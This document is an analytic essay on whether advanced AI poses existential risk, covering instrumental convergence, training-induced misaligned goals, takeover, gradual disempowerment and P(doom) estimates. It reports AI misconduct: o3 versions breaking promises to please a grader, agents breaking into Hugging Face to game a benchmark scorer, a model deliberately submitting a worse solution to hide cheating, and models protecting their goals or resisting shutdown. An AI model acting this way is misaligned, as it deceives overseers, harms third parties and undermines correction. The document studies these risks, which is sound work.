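Something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow could do a great deal with a billion dollars, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire because he would rather have the time it would take. Thorstad could also use the money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people and the rule of law. To argue from instrumental convergence to catastrophe, someone has to show that many AI systems would pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown this.

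Some people answer that seeking power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for a human. Gallow replies that a downside is something an agent wants to avoid, so the answer assumes knowledge of the AI's desires that we don't have. He is right about downsides such as guilt or boredom. But Thorstad and Gallow also face a risk of failure if they go after great wealth, and that risk shrinks as an agent becomes more capable. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that there is some truth in instrumental convergence but that it is unlikely to predict much, because often nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The prediction is stronger for an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power, the case that matters most here.

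Gallow grants Bostrom's side a lot and then checks what follows. He assumes that a superintelligence's desires are a random sample from all possible desires, including desires about how it gets what it wants. In any one-off choice between two acts, it is then equally likely to prefer either. That applies to a choice between killing everyone and leaving them alone. But Gallow does find biases in more complicated decisions:

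- With three or more options, the AI is somewhat more likely to choose one that leaves less to chance. Good and bad possibilities tend to cancel out in an uncertain option, so it is less often the best one, or the worst.
- In a series of decisions, the AI is more likely to choose acts that allow more choices later, as the robot did at the fork.
- In many simple cases it is more likely to keep its desires than to change them.

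None of these is a bias towards getting rid of people. A world without people might offer fewer choices, because other agents create many of the decisions anyone faces. A preference for more choices can even work against survival. Gallow describes a game in which the AI can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If it plays and survives, it gets the same choice again. Other things being equal, an AI with random desires will probably play, because more choices lie in that direction. An act that is more likely than another can also still be very unlikely. Someone asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500 million than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

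The bias towards keeping desires is the most worrying of the three, because an AI with bad goals would have a reason to stop people from correcting them. Gallow's example works much like the tree. If the AI keeps its present desires, it can later choose whichever of two prizes it likes better, whereas new desires would commit it to one of them. It is comparing the better of two outcomes with a single outcome, so if the values it places on them are independent draws from the same distribution, it keeps its desires two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the principle behind this, arguing that an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it and so isn't failing to do what it requires. This might show that abandoning a goal is not irrational, but it gives less reason to expect that an AI that plans ahead would let anyone change its goals, because it still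 has the old ones when it decides.

Thorstad's main argument against the theorems is that their results depend on how someone divides outcomes into states. He replaces shutdown with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the AI counts sheep forever. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the AI would probably go there. If the robot's tree had five sheep-counting end states and three others, the best end state would be a sheep-counting one with probability 5/8. Anyone worried by Turner's result could therefore protect humanity by telling AI systems about Dreamland, which is absurd. A sensible agent would treat five ways of counting sheep as much the same thing, so the number of states is not a reliable guide to what an agent would do.

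Thorstad also doubts that we can learn much about real agents from the shuffles. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, and adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more shuffles that favour crime. But it isn't luck that he is not a criminal, because his upbringing didn't assign his values by shuffling them. This seems to me the decisive point about the theorems. They show why a wide range of possible goals would give an AI a reason to avoid shutdown, but they can't give the probability that a particular AI will do so, which requires looking at how AI systems get their goals.

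### How training could produce the wrong goals

Developers train a language model rather than writing goals into it. They first train it to predict text, using an enormous amount of human writing. Then they use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model to do more of what scored well. The scores depend on what the model did, and several different goals could have led it to do the same thing.

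Sometimes developers reward the wrong thing. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering them. Another system was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, but it was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top. It stood the red brick on end and let it fall.

A system can also learn the wrong goal from a sensible reward. One agent that learned to open chests with keys also picked up the goal of collecting keys. When researchers put it in a place with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests. Developers may not notice this kind of mistake before release, because they can't yet read a model's goals from its internal workings. A system with the goal of disempowering people would also have good reason to hide it.

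Thorstad accepts all of this but thinks it falls far short of catastrophe. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would have to care far too little about not disempowering humanity, or care so much about something else that it would disempower humanity to achieve it. The bucket and the keys examples come from very simple systems, and a model trained on most of human knowledge understands why they are mistakes. Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad put that plan to GPT-4o, by then an old model, and it refused, explaining that the point of curing cancer was to save lives and reduce suffering.

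This is a strong answer to the old worry that an AI would take every request literally, like a genie granting wishes. Modern models usually work out what people mean, and most of the time they act on it. But GPT-4o's reply shows only that it knew what a decent AI would do. It doesn't show that a model would act on that knowledge in the middle of a long task, especially after reinforcement learning has rewarded it for getting results.

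Thorstad also argues against a stronger claim than the second premise. He denies that a wide range of intelligent agents would seek catastrophic amounts of power, but the premise requires only that some would. If 100 systems each had an independent 2% chance of acquiring a dangerous goal, the chance that at least one did would be about 87%. In practice the chances wouldn't be independent, because companies use similar methods and often copy one another. This similarity could make the true figure much lower, but it could also cause many systems to go wrong in the same way.

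### Models that pursue the grader's approval

A model whose goal is honesty and one whose goal is a high score will behave alike as long as the grader rewards honesty. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The team, from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

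They trained copies of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One set described an OpenAI grader that rewarded finishing the task at any cost, and OpenAI leaders who insisted on honesty. The other set reversed the two. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish only by breaking that promise. They ran the test about 300 times for each copy.

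| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted the task finished | Broke its promise when it believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In one transcript that the researchers selected, the late version recalled that OpenAI's leaders would treat any broken promise as a failure. It reasoned that the grader would check only whether the code passed its tests, and it broke the promise. This counts against Thorstad's argument, because the model understood what its developers wanted and did something else.

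The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. They made the grader's preference conflict with those of users and OpenAI's leaders, and with a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's influence grew during training while the balance between the other authorities changed much less, so the late version wasn't simply more obedient to anyone with authority. Training that rewarded cheating had a similar effect on other models. In one coding test, it raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5.

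This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model care about its grader's verdict, at least in some situations, but it doesn't show why the model cares. A model might want approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal from being trained away, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count both as reward-seeking. The difference matters for the second premise, because only the model with another goal would have a reason to turn against its overseers once they could no longer affect it. The evidence for growth during training also comes from a single run and mostly from short tasks. It concerns what reinforcement learning does without safety training, so it can't establish how the released o3 behaved.

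Even reading the model's written reasoning may not answer the question. OpenAI found that by the end of such training, models sometimes reasoned about their graders so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was being tested.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills on a benchmark called ExploitGym. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that OpenAI said the agents did this to steal the benchmark's solutions. Investigators from two safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI and came to a somewhat different view of the motive.

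In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours and spent the following days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working in isolation exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the scorer worked.

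This resembles instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents had a narrow goal, and in pursuing it they sought information, access to other people's computers and one another's help. The goal lasted for days and spread across hundreds of separate agents. But the goal was only to do well on a test, and nothing in the findings shows that the agents wanted power for anything else. At least one agent refused to join in because it considered the activity malicious, according to a passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*.

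Indifference to the victims is one possible explanation. A milder one draws on *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, which distinguishes knowing what an action would cause from giving that knowledge any weight when acting. An agent that has spent a long time trying to get past an obstacle might be able to explain the harm perfectly well and still ignore it. Better training might fix that more easily than a settled hostility to people, though the company whose computers were attacked would suffer the same harm either way. The investigators' evidence is also limited, because they had little time and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

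### Protecting goals and concealing cheating

Bostrom predicted that an AI would try to preserve its goals, and some current models behave in ways that suggest this tendency. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* reports that models sometimes adjust their actions based on how they will affect later versions, and sometimes describe those versions as their future selves. Such a model could behave in whatever way it expected would preserve its goals, and developers would see only the good behaviour.

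Such models can connect how they act now with what their successors will be like, an ability that Omohundro and Bostrom could only suppose AI would have. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence that any of them has a lasting goal, because it appears only sometimes and a model can consider a strategy in one task without keeping to it in the next. Even a model that did protect a goal might be protecting one its developers wanted it to have.

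At least one model has also hidden its cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case that Anthropic documented, in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A single episode can't show that the model had any aim beyond that task, but a developer who looked only at the score would have had no reason to suspect cheating.

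## How AI could end in extinction or permanent loss of control

The argument's last two premises are that people will not stop a dangerous AI, and that the result will be extinction or permanent disempowerment. Neither follows from the first two, because even if an AI were cleverer than everyone and had terrible goals, people might switch it off in time, or survive the damage and rebuild. Researchers have described four main ways humanity might fail to do either, and only one of these, a sudden takeover, requires the AI to be misaligned.

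| Route | Must AI be misaligned? | How capable must it be? | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover | Yes | Able to outwit governments | It gains control of physical systems before anyone shuts it down |
| Gradual disempowerment | No | Better and cheaper than people at most work | Institutions stop needing people, who can't win back their influence |
| Deliberate misuse | No | Able to help a few people kill on a vast scale | Someone wants to do it, and defences fail |
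| Accumulated harms | No | Possibly far short of superintelligence | A weakened society suffers a shock and never recovers |

### Takeover and misuse

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual account of a takeover. People notice that an AI has the wrong goal and try to correct it or shut it down, but it resists. If it has become superintelligent by then, it can predict and block their attempts.

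This account assumes that the AI can hide its intentions until it can win, and can then keep running without its makers' consent. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would have to become much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, getting into real-world systems and resisting shutdown. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got into a real company's systems, but a takeover would require keeping control of such systems while governments tried to retake them.

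The risk of misuse doesn't depend on AI having harmful goals, because a person supplies the motive. Perfectly obedient AI could even make misuse easier. The main worry is that AI will give small groups the expert knowledge to make biological or chemical weapons, which would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. But most people who commit mass murder want someone to survive, if only themselves or their own side. Misuse is therefore a more plausible cause of enormous loss of life than of extinction, unless the attackers lost control of an attack's effects.

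### How people could lose control gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that humanity could lose control without any AI attempting a takeover. Its premise is that economies and governments mostly serve people because they need people. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and because the buyer earns money doing something else. Pay for labour has been about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. If AI did nearly all the work more cheaply, most of that pay would stop reaching households, and companies would have less reason to make what households want.

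Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. Countries that live off oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't have to tax them. A government that lived off taxes on AI profits and used AI to put down protests would need its citizens even less. Similarly, an idea that ruins the communities that adopt it usually dies out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it however much it harmed people.

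Every AI in this scenario might do exactly what its owner asks. A company that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, and countries face the same pressure from their rivals. Workers might see little cause for alarm until late. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete. Using one institution to correct another can also backfire. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would keep their standard of living but would depend on a state that no longer depended on them.

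Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, perhaps better off than now, but have less and less say in what happens. In absolute disempowerment, which could end in extinction, people can't meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. Relative disempowerment is harder to classify, because on Greaves's definition it would be an existential catastrophe only if it destroyed most of the future's expected value, and a comfortable population that no longer governed itself might have lost much less than that.

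Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse. People notice what is happening to them, form movements and fight back, so he finds it implausible that a society would slide into disaster without serious conflict. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

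Jedlička is right that the slide would probably meet open opposition, and Sanders's proposed ban is already an example. But Kulveit and colleagues consider why people wouldn't notice and organise, and answer that companies that profit from replacing workers will spend some of the profits on influencing governments and public opinion. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so the opposition would also have to succeed while others still needed people's work.

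### Smaller harms that add up

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes "decisive" risks, in which an abrupt event such as a takeover causes the catastrophe, from "accumulative" ones. In the accumulative case, a series of less severe disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

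Her illustration is set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids. Constant surveillance has made citizens afraid to speak freely, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. A healthy society might cope with any one of these problems, but together they leave it poorly equipped to handle another crisis.

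*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats gradual and accumulative loss of control as a single class, but the difference between them matters for prevention. In gradual disempowerment, people may lose influence over the economy even as it booms, whereas in Kasirzadeh's accumulative scenario, society falls apart. Backup power supplies and reliable news would make such a collapse less likely, but they would do little to keep people necessary.

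Kasirzadeh's hypothesis rests on modest assumptions about AI, since most of the harms in her scenario are worse versions of existing ones. But it also assumes that society could never recover from the collapse, which is a very strong assumption. Societies have recovered from plague, famine and world war. Fragility makes disaster more likely, but it doesn't show that the survivors could never rebuild, and even a century without recovery wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible.

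### Why killing everyone is so hard

A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually repopulate the world. To leave fewer than 4,000, it would have to kill more than 99.99995%. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, gives the 99.99% example in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, where he describes his team's study of the question. The team began as sceptics because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely scattered. Their hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They tried to refute it by asking whether an AI that wanted to exterminate humanity could do so by any of three means:

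- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter.
- **Disease.** Engineered pandemics might kill nearly everyone they reached, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to find another way to kill them.
- **Climate change.** Ordinary warming would leave some habitable places. Much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave none, but an AI would have to arrange their production on an industrial scale while evading international monitoring.

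The isolated communities show why the last step is so difficult. Suppose 1,000 of them survive the initial disaster, and each has a 1% chance of lasting. If their fates were independent, the chance that all would die out is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. But their fates would not be independent if an AI kept hunting for survivors, or if the whole planet became too hot to live on.

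Vermeer's team therefore concluded that to succeed, an AI would need the goal of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to carry on after society had collapsed, and the ability to persuade people to help it while hiding what it was doing. None of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. Even so, Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally, and he concludes that extinction through AI is not an absurd idea.

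The most doubtful item on the list is the goal of causing extinction, because an AI that already ran the economy could kill everyone as a side effect, for example by covering farmland with power plants and data centres. People have wiped out many species this way without any hostility toward them. The RAND team didn't include this among the three methods of killing people it examined.

### Why disempowerment needs less

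The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) makes a different objection, that conquerors seldom need to kill everyone. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or roughly one in every 7,800 inhabitants. An AI that had taken control by forcing a surrender could then exterminate humanity by any method and as slowly as it liked.

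The example leaves out that the German army had already invaded the country, and that the occupation lasted only five years before other countries defeated Germany. Permanent disempowerment would require the AI to control everyone able to mount a rescue and to keep that control indefinitely, whereas extinction would require no further effort once it had happened.

Disempowerment still requires weaker assumptions overall than extinction. An AI that could exterminate humanity in the way Vermeer describes would already control vital physical systems, have human helpers and be able to run without society, so it would need little else to rule. To cause extinction, it would also have to find and kill the last few thousand people, and have a reason to do so. Gradual disempowerment doesn't require an AI that wants to rule.

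Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, insist on separate arguments for extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment, because evidence that AI could cause one of them doesn't show that it could cause another. They divide the total risk like this:

$$P(E) = P(C)\,(1-Q) + P(E \text{ without } C)$$

Here E is any of the three outcomes, C is a catastrophe on the scale of civilisation caused by AI, and Q is the probability of avoiding all three outcomes if C happens. Suppose, using invented figures, that C has a probability of 10%, Q is 95%, and there is a 2% chance that people permanently lose control without any such catastrophe. The total risk is then 0.5% + 2% = 2.5%, and four-fifths of it comes from losing control without a catastrophe. RAND's findings are a reason to think that Q is high, at least for extinction, but they have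 no bearing on the 2%.

### Is human weakness the real danger?

Critics often say in the press that we should worry about human stupidity and malice instead of superintelligence. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct their argument, AI can threaten human survival only through human failings, such as carelessness, greed or ignorance. Reducing those failings would therefore reduce the risk, and they are worth reducing anyway. The critics conclude that there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence and AI takeover.

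Swoboda and colleagues agree that this approach would reduce many risks, but they reject the conclusion. Researchers in different places might each act sensibly, yet others could combine their work into something dangerous. A defender of the argument could call this a failure to cooperate, and therefore a human failing. But by that standard every technological accident is due to human failings, and the claim becomes trivial. Even if every bridge collapse can be traced to a mistake, engineers still have to study metal fatigue to know which mistakes to look for. Similarly, people may have to study AI takeovers to find out which failings matter.

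They also doubt that people can overcome their weaknesses well enough. Hinton and Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, disagree so deeply about the danger that at least one of them must be fundamentally wrong.

This reply works, and the argument from human weakness may even support the premise that people will not stop a dangerous AI. If AI is safe only when people are careful, and people often aren't, nobody should be confident that they will stop a dangerous one. The critics' argument is most convincing about misuse, because the police can catch a would-be mass murderer without knowing how AI acquires its goals.

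### Checkpoints

Another popular objection is that people will have many opportunities to intervene. On this view, to lose control, people would have to build a superintelligence, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the entire economy, let the AI access terrible weapons and then fail to switch it off. Pinker's advice about a malevolent, all-powerful computer was "don't build one". Blake Richards and colleagues argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity because it would need people to supply its power and chips, much as people need plants for oxygen. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice that an AI was exterminating them and turn off the computers. By 2023 he was warning of existential risk, though mainly from misuse.

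Swoboda and colleagues doubt that any checkpoint would work once a superintelligence exists. They expect that it could make money on financial markets, manipulate people, break into military networks and copy itself to many places before anyone tried to shut it down. They see more promise in the decision whether to build one, but developers would have to recognise a dangerous system in advance and all agree to stop. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit where Uuk works, called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading AI company joined it. That is only weak evidence of what companies would do if they faced a specific and obvious danger.

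They also dismiss the later checkpoints too quickly. They conclude from the definition of superintelligence that it would succeed at almost anything it tried, which comes close to assuming the omniscience that Pinker complains about. However clever an AI is, it can't run on chips that nobody has made or hack a weapon that isn't connected to anything. It might persuade someone to make the chips or connect the weapon, but it could also fail or give itself away in the attempt.

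Sienicki and Sienicki explain why an off switch might not work even against much less capable AI. Someone has to detect the danger in time, find every system involved and have the authority to stop them all. There also has to be another way to do whatever the AI was doing. If a hospital can't treat its patients without the AI, its managers may be very reluctant to turn it off.

This kind of dependence also makes having several checkpoints less useful than it might seem. If there were five and each independently had a 50% chance of stopping the threat, it would get past them all only about 3% of the time. But competition can lead a company to build a dangerous system and its customers to rely on it, so one cause could weaken several checkpoints at once.

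### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, give a more developed reason to expect people to stay in control. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they count as normal technologies even though both changed society enormously, and they reject the common picture of AI as something like a separate species. Their view is partly a prediction about the foreseeable future and partly advice about how to treat AI.

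Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on the difference between inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it. A new model may do well in an exam and still be of little use to a hospital until the hospital has tested it, retrained its staff and satisfied regulators. They argue that in safety-critical work, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do. They therefore expect AI's effects to arrive gradually and existing institutions to be able to control it.

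This is a good answer to stories in which AI is running armies and power stations soon after its invention. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, oliviahelens suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if so, that isn't evidence that the essay is wrong.

A better reply is that adoption has not been slow inside AI companies, since AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The attack on Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, so a hospital's caution about new software could not have prevented it. Terrorists also don't need a regulator's approval, so the rules that slow down hospitals don't apply to them in practice.

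Slow adoption also does not rule out gradual disempowerment, which could happen through decades of sensible decisions to let AI do one more job. Slow adoption would give people more time to object and to write better rules, as they did for aviation and medicine. But as Sienicki and Sienicki point out, institutions can improve and still fall behind what they are trying to control.

Much of the disagreement is about whether organisations that keep people in charge can compete with those that don't. Hospitals can, as long as regulators hold all of them to similar standards. It is much less clear who could hold rival armies, or AI companies in different countries, to a common standard.

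## How likely it is, and whose estimates to trust

The best-known estimate of the danger comes from Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who said in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was above 10%. Harford's *The problem with P(doom)* (2026) reports that Hinton told the BBC a figure of 10% was "not unreasonable", but Hinton also said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

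People in the field call such a figure a P(doom), short for "probability of doom". Two of these figures are comparable only if they cover the same outcome and the same period. Hubinger's estimate covers everyone's death within ten years, while others include permanent disempowerment, run to 2100 or have no deadline.

### An estimate built from six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) is the most careful early attempt to show where such a number comes from. Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, split the argument for the danger into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability that all six premises are true.

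| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% | 52% |
| Building AI that won't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building AI that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
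| Some systems in use seek power this way and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Small changes to the premises can raise it that much. For example, adding 15 percentage points to each of the four middle figures would nearly triple the estimate, to 14%. The estimate also excludes misuse of AI and gradual disempowerment by AI that does what its owners ask.

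One objection is that this method makes almost anything look unlikely. Many people hesitate to put more than 80% on any claim about the future. If they give 80% to each of six steps, the product is 26%, and with twelve steps it is 7%. Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. The product also leaves out catastrophes that might happen even if one of the premises is false.

Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suspected this fallacy in the online discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*. He also argued that if a claim is true, someone who studies it carefully shouldn't end up 94% confident that it is false. But this argument helps only people who already think the claim is true. He mentioned an exception: someone who knows an urn holds balls of seventeen colours can reasonably be confident the next one won't be magenta.

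Carlsmith replied that refusing to divide a claim into steps can hide how many things have to happen for it to be true. Someone who feels that an AI takeover is 30% likely may never have asked whether people would act after the first trillion dollars of damage. He doubted that more than about half of the risk came from scenarios in which his premises failed, so including them would at most roughly double his figure. Another participant in the discussion said that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. A long list of separate routes to disaster can also make the risk seem too high, since each route seems to add to it.

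Both sides have a point, so a sensible test is to divide the question in more than one way and see whether the answer changes. Carlsmith did some of this in an appendix that used fewer premises. He also told his critics that his range ran from 0.1% to 40%, a 400-fold difference.

### Four ways to survive

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) ask how humanity could survive advanced AI. They describe four "survival stories" and treat them as layers of protection, so that AI destroys humanity only if all four fail. Their definition of destruction covers extinction, a drastic and lasting fall in population, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, within a few thousand years. It leaves out a future in which AI governs but people remain free in their own lives, which could still be permanent disempowerment.

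In the first story, technical progress plateaus because scientific barriers stop AI from ever becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Those barriers would have to last for thousands of years, and preventing superintelligence would not be enough. Millions of AI systems only as capable as people might be able to destroy humanity if they ran much of the economy and controlled weapons. A shortage of training data could slow progress for decades, but that is a poor reason to expect it to stop for millennia.

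In the second story, a cultural plateau, humanity bans the research. Governments would have to agree that the danger was real, give up large benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. Cappelen and colleagues think accidents might persuade them, the way the Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. But cars kill over a million people a year and nobody has banned them, and no ban prompted by an accident has lasted a thousand years.

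The third story is alignment, where powerful AI has no wish to destroy humanity. An AI that was indifferent to people would be enough, as long as it had no reason to get rid of them. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict anyway, because AI uses scarce resources and people will try to control it. Companies will also build AI workers to help them beat competitors, so the AI's goals will conflict with some people's interests from the start. Even a harmless AI that flew off into space wouldn't solve the problem, because its makers would go back to work on one that stayed and did something useful.

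In the fourth story, oversight, people detect and disable every AI that plans to destroy them. But overseers and off switches sometimes fail, and even a 0.1% chance of destruction each year adds up to about 86% over 2,000 years. AI could help improve oversight, but safety might fall behind at times, and developers who felt safe would be tempted to build something more powerful.

If *s* is the chance that a story succeeds once the earlier ones have failed, then

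$$P(\text{doom}) = (1-s_1)(1-s_2)(1-s_3)(1-s_4)$$

Cappelen and colleagues work this out for several imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | P(doom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
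| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The pessimist's probability of destruction is 6,561 times the strong optimist's. The paper mistakenly applies this ratio to their probabilities of survival, which differ by less than a factor of three. It also gives a 24% to 81% probability of destruction for someone who assigns each story a probability between 5% and 25%, but the 24% should be 32%.

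Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% and that the strong optimist is too confident. Someone who gave the two plateaus a combined 80% chance would still need to be 75% confident that alignment or oversight would work to get the risk down to 5%. Their argument is a useful challenge to people who dismiss the danger without saying how humanity will escape it.

But the formula doesn't avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, because it also multiplies several numbers to get the probability of doom. Adding a fifth survival story with any chance of success would lower the answer again. On the other hand, the stories may fail together, as the checkpoints against a takeover might, and judging each one separately would then give too low a figure.

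The stories also lead to different policies, some of them uncomfortable. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI evades the safety system and kills everyone. If the city had been destroyed, there might have been a ban. They suggest putting more effort into getting bans passed after accidents, which they note may favour holding companies liable for harm over licensing AI in advance. They don't argue against preventing accidents, and the case for allowing one would be weak, because people would certainly die and a lasting ban might not follow. Campaigners could instead cite near-accidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face, to argue for a ban.

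### What researchers and forecasters expect

Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. Alexander reports that the 2024 survey included 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, which the survey treated as a single outcome, at 10% or more. Of all respondents, 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

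A year earlier, 1,321 researchers answered a question about the same combined outcome, with no deadline. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. Some very high answers raised the mean, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The surveys have worded the question in more than one way, which may partly explain the apparent rise in 2024.

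These surveys show that serious worry is common among people who publish AI research. They are much weaker evidence about the size of the risk, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting wars, laws or the behaviour of companies.

Superforecasters are people who have been unusually accurate on short-range questions about world events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 80 of them and 89 experts for the four-month Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. The experts' median estimate for extinction through AI was 3%, according to Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. Kauk notes that the superforecasters' estimate was lower by roughly a factor of ten.

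Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress now have answers. On average, the superforecasters had given a 9.7% chance to the advances that happened, and the experts had given 24.6%. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds that over the 18 months to October 2026, superforecasters again underestimated progress most, AI experts did somewhat better, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

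This is a good reason to trust superforecasters less about the first premise of the argument, that AI will far surpass people. It has little bearing on the other premises, because an engineer who is right about how quickly AI will improve can still be wrong about whether a government would shut it down.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about the risk to work through their differences. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) report in *Why They Disagree* that months of discussion brought the two groups little closer.

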